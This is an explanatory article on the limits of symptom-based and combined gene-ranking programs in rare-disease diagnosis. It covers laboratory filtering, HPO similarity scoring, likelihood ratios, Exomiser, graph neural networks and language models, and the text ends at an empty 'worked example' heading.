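# The limits of AI gene prioritisation in rare-disease diagnosis

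## The steps from a patient's symptoms to a confirmed genetic diagnosis

The European Union defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. Thousands of such diseases exist, and over 400 million people live with one, according to Bridges, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a standard benchmark for phenotype-driven variant and gene prioritisation algorithms*. Many result from a fault in a single gene, a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for making one protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and two copies of most of them, one from each parent. One damaged copy is enough to cause a dominant disease. A recessive disease occurs only when both copies are damaged, so parents with one damaged copy each are usually healthy.

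A person's full DNA sequence, or genome, has 3.2 billion pairs of chemical letters. About 1.5% of it, called the exome, codes for protein. A laboratory can sequence the whole genome or only the exome. Each difference between the patient's DNA and a standard reference sequence is called a variant. Everybody has millions of variants, nearly all harmless, and diagnosis means finding the one or two that cause the patient's disease. *AI in variant analysis* reports that the average wait for a genetic diagnosis ranges from 4 to 19 years across high-income countries.

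A gene prioritisation program uses a patient's phenotype (observable features, including symptoms, signs and test findings) to rank genes by how likely each is to be the causal gene, the one whose altered copy or copies explain the disease. A phenotype-only ranker uses no DNA data, while a combined ranker also uses the variants from the patient's own sequence. Ranking is one step in a longer process that starts in a clinic and ends with a signed laboratory report.

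### From the clinic to a shortlist of variants

A hypothetical four-year-old girl has been deaf from birth and has fainted twice while running. Her heart tracing shows a prolonged QT interval, which means the heart muscle takes too long to recharge between beats. Her parents are healthy. A specialist might recognise Jervell and Lange-Nielsen syndrome, a recessive disease that most often results from damage to both copies of the gene *KCNQ1*, but nobody in her clinic has seen a case.

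Someone has to put her phenotype into a form that a computer can use, usually with the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of coded terms arranged from general to specific. Her deafness becomes "Sensorineural hearing impairment" (HP:0000407), which sits beneath the broader "Hearing impairment". *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a consortium of North American hospitals and laboratories, doctors mostly send in their clinic notes and laboratory staff pick out the terms. It advises against making busy doctors fill in coded forms, because their descriptions may become less detailed. If the girl's referral mentions her deafness but not her fainting, every later step that depends on the phenotype works with half of it. A young patient's phenotype may also be incomplete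 because some features of a disease appear only with age.

The laboratory then takes blood from the girl and both parents, a set that geneticists call a trio. The table gives typical counts for one genome, taken from *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice* (Bagger, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2024). The figures down to 1,500 are approximate means from six Danish patients, and the range for trios is a general one.

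| Step | Variants left |
|---|---|
| Sequencing | just over 5 million |
| Quality control | 4.8 million |
| Removal of common variants | 200,000 |
| Restriction to protein-coding and splice-site variants | 2,400 |
| Removal of variants that look benign | 1,500 |
| Inheritance pattern, with both parents sequenced | 10–30 |

Exome sequencing starts with fewer variants than genome sequencing. In *Diagnostic yield and clinical utility of whole exome sequencing*, removing common variants reduced the number per patient from about 109,000 to 10,702. Matching these to disease genes left 2,756, and further filtering left about 65 variant-disease pairs for a person to examine.

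**Quality control** removes sequencing errors. In *Effective variant filtering and expected candidate variant yield*, Pedersen, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared children with their parents to set the thresholds. A child has between zero and two truly new variants in the exome, so most variants that appear in the child but in neither parent are errors. Variants that the child shares with one parent are probably real. Pedersen and colleagues required a genotype-quality score of at least 20 (roughly a 1-in-100 chance of error) and required 20% to 80% of the DNA fragments covering the position to carry the variant. These thresholds kept 98.6% of the variants that parents had passed on. They can also remove real mosaic variants, which exist in only some of the patient's cells and may therefore appear in fewer than 20% of the fragments.

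**Removal of common variants** works because a variant that one person in twenty carries usually cannot explain a disease that one in 100,000 has. The frequency cut-off depends on the type of inheritance. Genomics England's *Rare Disease Genome Analysis Guide*, which describes the pipeline that serves Britain's National Health Service (NHS), sets it at 0.1% for dominant disease and 1% for recessive disease in most reference populations. The recessive cut-off is higher because healthy carriers can pass these variants on, which allows them to be more common.

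A disease-causing variant can exceed this limit if it is a founder variant, which many members of a population inherit from one ancestor, or if it makes only some of its carriers ill. Genomics England therefore lets through variants with a record of causing disease up to a frequency of 5%. It also exempts a hand-made list of three variants, in the genes *ABCA4*, *TYR* and *FECH*, from the frequency test. These exceptions protect only variants that have already been recognised.

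Filtering by **predicted effect on the protein** removes a larger share of the variants it receives than any other filter, about 99% of the remaining 200,000. It keeps those that change a protein or sit where the cell splices a gene's message together. The Danish patients had on average 83 variants likely to disable a gene and 748 missense variants, which swap one amino acid for another. Most of the discarded variants lie outside the coding sequence. Many are probably harmless, but they are discarded because nobody can yet interpret most new non-coding variants. The German clinic in *Lessons Learned from Translating Genome Sequencing to Clinical Routine* also keeps known disease variants outside the coding sequence and any variant with a high predicted effect on splicing.

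The parents' DNA lets the software filter variants by inheritance pattern. For a girl with healthy parents, it looks for new variants, which neither parent has, and for genes in which she has a damaging variant from each parent. Pedersen and colleagues counted about 18 candidates per genome: three new variants, ten from genes with two different variants, one with the same variant on both copies, and four on the X chromosome. When a child may have inherited a dominant condition from an affected parent, roughly 100 candidates remain, because the child inherits half of that parent's rare variants.

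Suppose the girl's father passed on a *KCNQ1* copy with a missing segment, and the software failed to detect the deletion. It would find only her mother's variant, and because the recessive disease requires variants in both copies, it would discard the correct gene. This happens in practice. Pedersen and colleagues recovered 21 of 24 small causal variants in one research cohort. The other three either were paired with a large deletion or duplication, which their method did not examine, or followed an unusual inheritance pattern. Data from healthy relatives can also lead the software to exclude the correct variant. By default, Genomics England's pipeline assumes that everyone with a disease genotype is ill, so it excludes a genotype that also occurs in an unaffected relative unless the laboratory asks for the looser setting.

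### Gene panels, and where a ranker fits

The next step is to match the remaining variants to the patient's phenotype. The established tool is the gene panel, a fixed list of genes that experts have chosen for a condition such as hearing loss. Genomics England publishes its panels in its PanelApp database and marks genes with strong evidence as "green". A green gene normally needs plausible disease-causing variants in more than three unrelated families with the phenotype. Two or three families are enough if there is also convincing laboratory or computational evidence.

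The pipeline then sorts variants into tiers. Tier 1 holds new variants, known disease variants and the most damaging rare variants in green genes. Tier 2 holds milder changes, such as inherited missense variants. Tier 3 holds plausible variants in genes outside the panel. Genomics England warns that the cause is sometimes in Tier 3, because the evidence for a gene was too weak when the panel was drawn up or staff applied the wrong panel. If the girl's referral mentioned only deafness, and the deafness panel left out genes known chiefly for heart rhythm, her variants in *KCNQ1* would be placed in Tier 3.

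Gene lists can also omit relevant genes because of differences in wording. Austin-Tse and colleagues give the example of a database that files the gene *GJB2* under "hearing loss", so a search for "deafness" may miss it. They support updating panels every six months. The hospital described in *Implementation of comprehensive genome analysis in clinical sequencing at an academic institution* starts with short lists and, if those yield nothing, widens the search to related diseases and even to the entire exome.

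A ranker can replace the panel or supplement it. It orders genes for each patient using that patient's HPO terms, so nobody has to choose a condition in advance. *PhenoKG* (Zaripova, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) presents a phenotype-only ranker that orders about 8,000 genes. One of its proposed uses is as a pre-filter, which shortens or reorders the list of candidates before anyone judges the variants. A hard pre-filter that keeps the top 100 genes permanently excludes the causal gene if it ranks 101st, much as a panel excludes genes that are not on it. A soft pre-filter moves that gene down the list, where an analyst may still reach it. Genomics England runs panels alongside a combined ranker, Exomiser.

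### Review, classification and confirmation

A human analyst then takes over and asks which gene each variant affects, whether it damages that gene, what disease the gene causes and how well that disease fits the patient. The laboratory then formally classifies the plausible variants under the ACMG/AMP criteria. Their name comes from the two professional bodies that issued them, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). These criteria combine evidence such as the variant's frequency, earlier patients with the same variant, inheritance within families and laboratory experiments on the protein to place each variant in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. British laboratories also use supplementary guidelines from the Association for Clinical Genomic Science (ACGS,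 2024).

Almost a third of the filtered variants in the Danish patients were of uncertain significance, and fewer than 2.5% were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Patients had one pathogenic variant on average. Often it damaged only one copy of a recessive gene and had no obvious connection to the illness. So a variant classed as pathogenic may not be the cause of the patient's illness. The deaf girl could carry one well-known pathogenic variant in *GJB2*, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the diagnosis.

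Programs that predict whether a variant is damaging can contribute evidence, but Treccarichi, Vinci and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* that the programs' scores are not independent proof of pathogenicity. The programs learn from existing data and tend to favour well-studied genes and populations.

Experts do not always agree either. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, tested a draft points-based successor to the rules by giving specialist laboratories 30 variants with the same evidence for each. When classifications were grouped into three categories (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign), more than 90% matched for 28 of the 30 variants. For one deletion, however, 16 classifications were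 likely pathogenic and ten were uncertain, a difference that in practice decides whether a patient receives a diagnosis. The draft is not yet in clinical use, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes as late as July to how its trial calculator computes points.

Next, laboratory staff test the variant again by a separate method, often Sanger sequencing, an older technique that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. The repeat test catches sequencing errors from the first test, and using a fresh sample can reveal a mix-up of tubes, which Bagger and colleagues estimate, from their experience, affects about 1 in 3,000 samples. The final report generally includes only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants. Genomics England leaves this stage to NHS laboratory staff and states that its pipeline performs no clinical interpretation.

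A diagnosis needs a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in a gene with a definitive or strong link to a disease, and that disease must fit the patient's phenotype. Zaripova and colleagues draw these conditions from the ACMG/AMP criteria and from ClinGen, an American programme that grades the evidence linking genes to diseases. The genotype must also fit the disease's inheritance pattern, which for the girl means two damaged copies of *KCNQ1*, one from each parent. The laboratory must also have confirmed the finding. A high place in a ranking does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Standalone use means acting on the ranking without expert review and laboratory confirmation.

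### Recall@k, diagnostic yield and the patients without an answer

Recall@k is the share of patients whose correct answer ranks in the top k. Suppose ten patients have confirmed diagnoses, and a ranker puts their causal genes at places 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 14, 60 and 300. Recall@1 is then 30%, Recall@5 is 60% and Recall@10 is 70%.

Diagnostic yield is the share of tested patients who receive a confirmed diagnosis. If 25 patients are sequenced and ten receive one, the yield is 40%. Suppose a ranking program puts the confirmed gene in its top ten for seven of those ten patients. Its top-ten accuracy is 70% among diagnosed patients, but only 28% of all 25 patients have a list known to contain the right gene. The program also produces a top ten for each of the other 15 patients, but no one knows whether those lists include the right gene. Some writers use "diagnostic yield" for the accuracy of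 the ranking as well. Bridges and colleagues, for example, define it as the proportion of cases in which the cause is correctly identified, and apply the term to the performance of ranking programs.

Real diagnostic yields are similar to the invented one. Zaripova and colleagues put them at 30–50% for rare single-gene disorders, and lower for people from under-represented ancestries. *Genetic diagnosis of developmental disorders in the DDD study* reports that a British project diagnosed 27% of 1,133 children whom doctors had already investigated without success. So half or more of sequenced patients commonly go without a diagnosis.

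Some patients remain undiagnosed because the gene behind their disease is not yet known. Bagger and colleagues cite estimates that researchers discover about 250 disease genes a year and that as many as 6,000 single-gene conditions may still be undiscovered. Other patients have a variant in the right gene, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it causes disease, or the test cannot detect it. Exome sequencing in particular misses most non-coding variants and many large rearrangements. Filtering also removes some causal variants. A few patients have two genetic diseases whose combined symptoms match neither, and others may not have a single-gene disease. Laboratories keep the sequence data and return to it later with newer knowledge, a practice known as reanalysis.

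### The hours that review takes

Austin-Tse and colleagues surveyed their member laboratories and found that an average of 66 to 314 variants per case remained after filtering, before anyone had considered the phenotype. Analysis took 7.3 hours per case on average, mostly by doctoral-level analysts or genetic counsellors, and was the most expensive part of the test. De La Vega, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for a company that sells a ranking tool, give a far higher figure of 50 to 100 hours for 100 variants in *Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses*. The gap arises because their figure allows 30 to 60 minutes for each variant, while the survey's averages work out at one to seven minutes. Analysts dismiss most variants quickly and spend their time on a few. De La Vega and colleagues also note that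 in practice laboratories review only about ten variants per case.

Cases without an answer take longest because analysts can stop once they find a clear pathogenic variant but otherwise have to keep looking. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation*, which covered 22 patients with suspected immune disorders and earlier negative tests, estimates 4 to 8 hours per patient by hand and 1 to 2 hours with AI tools, but it did not time the two approaches head to head. In an in-house comparison of *GeneTerpret* with manual work by four of the developers' colleagues, the reported time per family fell from 3–10 hours to 15–20 minutes. In *Balancing automation and expertise*, an AI-assisted search for lupus-causing genes left 2,906 variants to review across a group of patients, compared with 8,391 for an expert-guided search on the same platform.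 At an assumed five minutes per variant, review would take 242 hours instead of 699.

Ranking genes saves analysts time only if they stop partway down the list and leave the remaining variants unread. Whether this is safe depends on how often the causal gene ranks above the stopping point. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend that analysts review the complete filtered set in every case, even after finding a likely cause, because a patient may have a second disease. If analysts follow this recommendation, a ranking helps them reach the likely answer sooner, which is valuable for a sick newborn, but the review takes just as long.

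## How computer programs rank genes from symptoms

The causal gene's rank depends on how the program compares the patient's symptoms with what researchers have recorded about each gene. Much of that record comes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) project, which publishes a vocabulary of symptoms and lists the terms that doctors have reported for each known disease and for the genes behind it. Most programs start from these lists but use them differently, and some add other kinds of data.

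### Measuring the similarity of two sets of symptoms

Semantic similarity uses the HPO's hierarchy to compare a patient's terms with a gene's, which avoids two problems with simply counting the terms they share. A count would give deafness as much weight as a prolonged QT interval, although far more genes cause deafness. It would also fail to match a patient whose doctor wrote "hearing impairment" with a gene filed under "sensorineural hearing impairment". *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization* (Masino, Dechene and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple version of semantic similarity from The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

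Each term t has an information content, which measures how specific it is:

IC(t) = −log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of genes that carry the term t or any narrower term beneath it. Masino and colleagues' data included 2,488 genes. The term at the top of the hierarchy applies to all of them, so its p is 1 and its information content is 0. A term that applies to only one gene has the highest possible information content, about 7.8 with natural logarithms.

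To compare two terms, the program finds the broader terms that include both and picks the one with the highest information content, called the most informative common ancestor. That ancestor's information content is the pair's similarity. For example, the most informative common ancestor of "Intellectual disability" and "Specific learning disability" is "Cognitive impairment". If the two terms are identical, their similarity is the information content of the term itself. For each of the patient's terms, the program finds the most similar term on the gene's list, then averages these similarities to get the gene's score.

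Suppose the deaf girl's record contains the terms sensorineural hearing impairment, prolonged QT interval and syncope (fainting). The table compares *KCNQ1* with an imaginary gene B, which causes fainting and conductive hearing loss (from a fault in the outer or middle ear). The gene counts are invented and the hierarchy is simplified, but the total of 2,488 genes comes from Masino and colleagues.

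| Patient's term | Genes covered | Best match in *KCNQ1* | Best match in gene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorineural hearing impairment | 250 | same term: 2.30 | "Hearing impairment", 400 genes: 1.83 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 20 | same term: 4.82 | top of the hierarchy: 0 |
| Syncope | 50 | same term: 3.91 | same term: 3.91 |
| Average | | 3.68 | 1.91 |

*KCNQ1* ranks first mostly because of the heart tracing. If the referral had mentioned only deafness, *KCNQ1* and the 249 other genes under that term would all score 2.30. Masino and colleagues give tied genes the average of their places, which would put *KCNQ1* 125th. Vague terms also lower the score. If someone had recorded "abnormal heart tracing", and that term covered 150 genes, the match would contribute at most 2.81 instead of 4.82. In Masino and colleagues' simulations, vague terms worsened the rankings much more than unrelated extra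 terms did.

Genes with long lists of recorded features have an unfair advantage because one of those features is more likely to resemble a given symptom by chance. Phenomizer, an early program that ranks diseases, corrects for this by comparing each score with the scores that random sets of HPO terms would get, as *A 26-hour system of highly sensitive whole genome sequencing for emergency management* explains. Masino and colleagues tried the same correction, drawing 100,000 random sets of terms for each gene and list length, but it made their rankings worse in both simulated patients and four real ones. The resulting p-value is the chance that random symptoms would match the gene at least this well, not the chance that the gene caused the disease. The uncorrected score isn't a probability either and is useful only for comparing genes.

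Real patients also have symptoms that nobody has recorded for their disease, and each one lowers a score averaged over all the patient's terms. PhenoBrain, the system in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, includes a measure that adds up the information content of only the overlapping terms, so an unexplained symptom has little effect on the score.

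None of these adjustments helps a gene that has no HPO terms, because there is nothing to compare. Masino and colleagues could rank 2,488 genes in 2014. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,680 genes linked to at least one single-gene disease in the HPO data, which is still less than a quarter of the protein-coding genes. Masino and colleagues' method also ignores findings that a doctor looked for and did not see.

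### Multiplying likelihood ratios

LIRICAL, short for Likelihood Ratio Interpretation of Clinical Abnormalities, does take absent findings into account. It scores diseases, and the user reads off the genes that cause them. For each disease D and each finding x, it calculates

LR(x) = P(x | D) / P(x | not D)

This likelihood ratio is the frequency of the finding among patients with the disease, divided by its frequency in the background population. Both figures come from the HPO database, according to *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases*. A ratio above 1 favours the disease, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. LIRICAL then multiplies the ratios together:

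post-test odds = pre-test odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The pre-test odds are a disease's odds before anyone considers the symptoms. By default, LIRICAL treats every disease in its database as equally likely, so each had a probability of 1 in 8,297 in Beckwith and colleagues' version.

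Take Jervell and Lange-Nielsen syndrome, with invented frequencies. Say that 95% of its patients are deaf, compared with 5% of other patients, which gives a ratio of 19. A prolonged QT interval occurs in 95% against 0.5%, a ratio of 190. Fainting occurs in 80% against 1%, a ratio of 80. If the girl has never fainted, the program uses the frequencies of *not* fainting instead: (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.20. Leaving the question blank has a different effect from answering no:

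| Fainting in the record | Its ratio | All ratios multiplied | Post-test probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80 | 288,800 | 97% |
| Not mentioned | none | 3,610 | 30% |
| Absent | 0.20 | 729 | 8% |

However, a four-year-old may not have fainted yet. Unless the frequencies take age into account, the absence of a symptom that develops later counts against the correct disease.

Unlike a similarity score, the result is meant as a probability, but it is valid only if the assumptions hold. Multiplying the ratios treats the findings as independent, but these are not, because a prolonged QT interval can cause fainting. If 40% of the other patients with a prolonged QT interval also faint, fainting adds a ratio of 2 instead of 80, and the probability drops from 97% to 47%. The frequencies can also be unreliable, since "80%" may mean four of only five published patients.

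The equal starting probabilities are also unrealistic, because a clinic for skeletal disease sees far more skeletal disease than cystic fibrosis. Beckwith and colleagues built ClintLR to address this, an extension that lets a doctor raise the starting probability for a group of diseases. At a setting of 5, each disease in the group goes from 1.2 in 10,000 to about 7.2 in 10,000. If the girl's cardiologist used this setting for a small group of inherited rhythm disorders, the 30% in the middle row would become about 72%. A wrong hunch can push the correct disease down the ranking, so Beckwith and colleagues advise trying several settings, including zero, when no promising candidate appears.

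The starting probabilities add up to 1 across the diseases in the database, which assumes that the patient has one of them. If the patient's disease is undescribed, LIRICAL may give every candidate a low probability, but it cannot identify the correct disease.

### Reaching genes that have no known disease

Exomiser, the ranker that Genomics England runs beside its panels, also uses evidence from animals. Bone, Washington and colleagues (2015), in *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes*, estimated that only about 35% of human protein-coding genes had a link to disease. Researchers have altered the mouse or zebrafish counterparts of many of the others, and databases describe the resulting abnormalities. Exomiser compares the patient's symptom terms separately with the gene's human diseases, mouse abnormalities and zebrafish abnormalities,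 using semantic similarity to match terms from different vocabularies. It gives each comparison a score between 0 and 1.

A fourth comparison uses proteins that work together, on the reasoning that faults in them often cause similar diseases. Exomiser simulates a random walk through a network of protein associations, starting at the candidate gene. Each step has a 70% chance of returning to the start, so the walk stays mostly near the candidate. The more often the walk visits a neighbouring gene, the more weight Exomiser gives to that gene's own phenotype match. Because this evidence is indirect, Exomiser scales it to a maximum of 0.6. The highest value from all the comparisons becomes the candidate gene's phenotype score.

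In one US National Institutes of Health patient with variants in *AARS2*, Exomiser found the match through the related gene *EARS2*, which causes a disorder of the cell's energy supply. Across nine families with 11 known diagnoses, five matches came from human disease records, one from mouse data and five from protein neighbours.

How much the animal data help is less clear. Bone and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and deleted the link between the causal gene and its disease, to imitate a new discovery. Adding mouse, fish and protein data then put the causal variant first much more often than human data alone. But the simulated patients' symptoms came straight from the official descriptions of their diseases. Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* that animal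 and protein data did not improve the ranking for ten real patients whose symptoms had no direct overlap with the records for their gene. Ten patients is a small sample, but I would give the result some weight because real cases of a new disease look more like these ten than like the simulated ones.

Two newer programs, SHEPHERD and PhenoKG, replace the separate comparisons with a single knowledge graph, which stores facts as points joined by labelled links. Their graph has 105,220 points, including symptoms, diseases, genes and biological pathways, and about 1.1 million links. SHEPHERD came first, as a 2022 preprint, and the Zitnik Lab announced its journal publication in *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis* (2025). PhenoKG, by Zaripova and colleagues, ranks genes from phenotypes alone.

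Both train a graph neural network, a program that represents each point as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the numbers of the point's neighbours. After a few rounds, a gene's numbers reflect its pathways, its partner proteins and the diseases of those partners. The network first learns to predict which points in the graph are linked, then trains on patients. It turns each patient's symptoms into another list of numbers, and training moves that list closer to the causal gene's list and further from those of wrong candidates. For a new patient, the genes whose lists are closest to the patient's rank highest.

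There are too few real patients to train these programs on, because most rare diseases appear only once or twice in any collection. SHEPHERD's developers trained it mainly on about 40,000 simulated patients covering more than 2,000 diseases. The simulator starts from a catalogued disease, drops some of its symptoms, makes others vaguer and adds unrelated ones. PhenoKG learned from 36,224 patients of the same kind. So although the graph contains much more than disease records, the simulated patients still come from curated disease descriptions.

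The graph lets a program find genes that have no direct link to a patient's symptoms. From a list of candidates drawn up by experts, SHEPHERD ranked *PRKAR1B*, then a gene with no known disease, in the top three for a patient who had none of the 21 symptoms linked to it. Genes with few or no links remain a problem because the network has little or nothing to learn from. Zaripova and colleagues write that someone would have to connect a new gene to the graph by hand, and they did not test how well that works. PhenoKG also searches only within two links of the patient's symptoms. Their test excluded 25 of 146 real patients because the causal gene lay further away.

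PhenoKG ranks genes by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Zaripova and colleagues describe this as ranking genes "by their probability of being causative", but a score of 0.8 does not mean that a gene has an 80% chance of being the cause.

SimPheny compares the patient with other patients rather than with gene descriptions. Cooperstein and colleagues used 767 diagnosed patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose earlier tests did not lead to a diagnosis. To compare two HPO terms, SimPheny adds up the information content of the ancestors they share and divides it by the total for all the ancestors of either term. It compares two patients by averaging the best matches between their terms in both directions. The program counts a match when a reference patient's diagnosed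 gene is also among the new patient's candidate genes.

SimPheny then estimates how often random symptoms would look this similar, and how often the gene would appear on a candidate list of that length by chance. It combines these into a single p-value, and the score is −log₁₀ of that value, so a score of 4.5 corresponds to about 3 in 100,000. The p-value describes how likely such a match is by chance, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the gene is wrong. Among patients with known diagnoses, about 18% of matches scoring 4.5 or higher pointed to the wrong gene.

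For one patient with unexplained brittle bones, Exomiser ranked the gene *KIF5B* low because no record connected it to the patient's symptoms. SimPheny ranked it first because an earlier patient with the same bone disease had a diagnosis in *KIF5B*. But SimPheny cannot identify a gene unless at least one reference patient has a diagnosis in it. The 767 reference patients had diagnoses in 592 genes, and adding three public collections raised the total to 2,939.

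### Language models and agents

Earlier methods depended largely on structured databases, according to *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*. Large language models learn from ordinary text, including textbooks and published case reports. In direct prompting, the user types in the patient's symptoms and asks for a ranked list. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to rank genes. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead asks for up to 20 diseases per patient, and software then matches each answer to a code in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases.

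Yang and colleagues also built their own model, RareSeek-R1. They trained an existing general model on 149,341 rare-disease texts, about a third of them hospital records of diagnosed patients, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning.

A language model can read a doctor's notes directly, without anyone first reducing them to HPO terms. RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first more than three times as often from full notes as from extracted terms. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the terms leave out, such as family history, scans, response to treatment and genetic findings. Because of the genetic findings, some notes may have contained part of the answer, so a test on full notes does not measure only how well the model ranks from symptoms.

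A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and the model can invent a link between a gene and a disease. Retrieval, in which software searches a database for facts relevant to the patient and adds them to the prompt, reduces both problems. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* describes a knowledge graph made from 509 publications on genetic diseases that affect the face. Retrieval from this graph improved the accuracy of every model in the test and made the answers less variable. The benefit depends on whether the database is current and covers the patient's disease.

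An agent goes further by letting the model choose its own searches. It might look up genes for two of the girl's symptoms, open a case report on the best candidate, find that the reported patients could all hear, and search again. In principle this can turn up a gene that no curated database yet links to a disease, if a recent paper or an animal study mentions it. DeepRare is one such system. Yang and colleagues call its gains modest and say it still needs accurate HPO terms, but they were presenting a rival model, and language models have improved since.

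Direct prompting ranks genes without calculating a score for each one. A model will write "80% likely" if asked for a percentage, but it doesn't calculate that figure from a table of frequencies, and asking again may produce a different number.

### Adding the patient's variants

A phenotype-only ranker gives two girls with the same symptoms the same list of genes, even if one has two damaged copies of *KCNQ1* and the other has none. A combined ranker also uses their genetic data, so it can rank the genes differently for each girl.

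Exomiser in its usual mode first filters the variants by rarity and inheritance, much as a laboratory does, and then gives each remaining variant a score for rarity and predicted damage. In Bone and colleagues' version, the rarity part is

max(0, 1 − 0.13533 × e^(100f))

where f is the variant's highest frequency in reference populations. The value is about 0.86 for an extremely rare variant, 0.63 at a frequency of 1%, and 0 at 2%. For a missense variant, Exomiser takes the most pessimistic of three prediction programs as the damage score. It multiplies rarity by damage, and for a recessive disease with two different variants it averages the two results.

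Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then merges the variant score with the phenotype score. Bone and colleagues fitted it on 10,000 disease-causing variants and 10,000 harmless ones. The formula has this form, with round weights chosen here for illustration:

combined score = 1 / (1 + e^(13 − 10 × phenotype − 9 × variant))

| Gene in the girl's results | Phenotype score | Variant score | Combined score |
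|---|---|---|---|
| *KCNQ1*, two damaging variants | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| *GJB2*, one well-known deafness variant | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Another heart-rhythm gene, one mild variant | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A gene needs both a good match to the symptoms and a suspicious variant to rank near the top. The combined score lies between 0 and 1, but it can overstate the probability that a variant caused the patient's disease. Half of the variants in the data used to fit the score caused disease, whereas a patient may have one causal variant among a hundred candidates. Even if a score of 0.96 were an accurate probability in the fitting data, the same evidence would give a probability of only about 20% for such a patient.

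LIRICAL includes variants more simply, by multiplying in another likelihood ratio for the patient's genotype. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* reports a patient with seven recorded symptoms, including low muscle tone and a hole in the heart, for whom LIRICAL ranked *ARID1B* first with a probability of 96%. The laboratory still had to classify the variant, and it reached "likely pathogenic" by combining six ACMG/AMP criteria, only one of which was based on the fit between the patient's features and the gene.

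Other combined rankers rely more on machine learning to weight the evidence. *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants* (Kelly, Szabo and colleagues, 2022) describes Xrare, which feeds symptom similarity and genetic evidence, including features modelled on the ACMG/AMP criteria, into a large set of decision trees. PhenIX uses the same variant filters as Exomiser but compares symptoms only with human diseases.

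SHEPHERD and SimPheny fall between the two types. They do not examine variants, but the list of genes they rank is usually based on the patient's DNA. Exomiser prepared SimPheny's lists, which had a median of 41 genes, so the sequence data had already ruled out nearly all other genes before SimPheny used the symptoms. PhenoKG accepts such a list but can also run without one.

Exomiser and LIRICAL can also run on symptoms alone. Exomiser then ranks genes only by its phenotype score. Yang and colleagues used it this way, on HPO terms that software had extracted from hospital notes. An accuracy figure for Exomiser may therefore come from a test on symptoms alone or on symptoms combined with genetic variants.

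## What a ranking based on symptoms can and cannot show

Two patients with the same symptoms may have faults in different genes. A program that ranks genes by symptoms alone gives both patients the same list, so its top gene can be right for only one of them. Its accuracy therefore depends on how often each gene causes those symptoms.

Cockayne syndrome, a recessive disease that stunts growth and damages the nervous system, has two known genes. About 70% of patients have variants in *ERCC6* and 30% in *ERCC8*, according to Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity*. If the two groups look alike, the best a program can do is put *ERCC6* first every time, which is right for 70% of patients. More training data on symptoms would not help. In general:

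best possible Recall@1 = the average, over all patients, of the largest P(gene | phenotype)

For Recall@k, add up the k largest probabilities instead. The limit varies enormously between diseases. These are Biesecker and colleagues' figures for patients with the typical features:

| Condition | Commonest gene | Its share of patients | Known genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystinosis (the amino acid cystine builds up in cells) | *CTNS* | 95.8% | 1 |
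| Marfan syndrome (weak connective tissue) | *FBN1* | 91–93% | 1 |
| Cockayne syndrome | *ERCC6* | 70% | 2 |
| Tuberous sclerosis (benign tumours in many organs) | *TSC2* | 69% | 2 |
| Bardet–Biedl syndrome (obesity, sight loss, extra fingers or toes) | *BBS1* | 23% | more than 27 |

At least 66 genes can cause recessive deafness with no other symptoms. The share of cases caused by each gene can differ between populations, so a program tuned to patients in one country may rank the wrong gene first in another.

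The best possible score depends on the description as well as the disease, because a fuller description can separate some patients whose genes cause slightly different illnesses. Existing programs can fall well short of that score. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, gave a language model a written diagnostic procedure and a set of databases to search. On 1,243 published cases, it ranked the correct disease first in 59.3%, compared with 26.5% for the same model without them, so many of the original misses came from poor method or missing knowledge. Among 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the improvement was much smaller, from 16.7% to 20.4%. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap any program could close from symptoms, because the share of cases each gene causes has not been measured for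 presentations that unusual.

### A worked example

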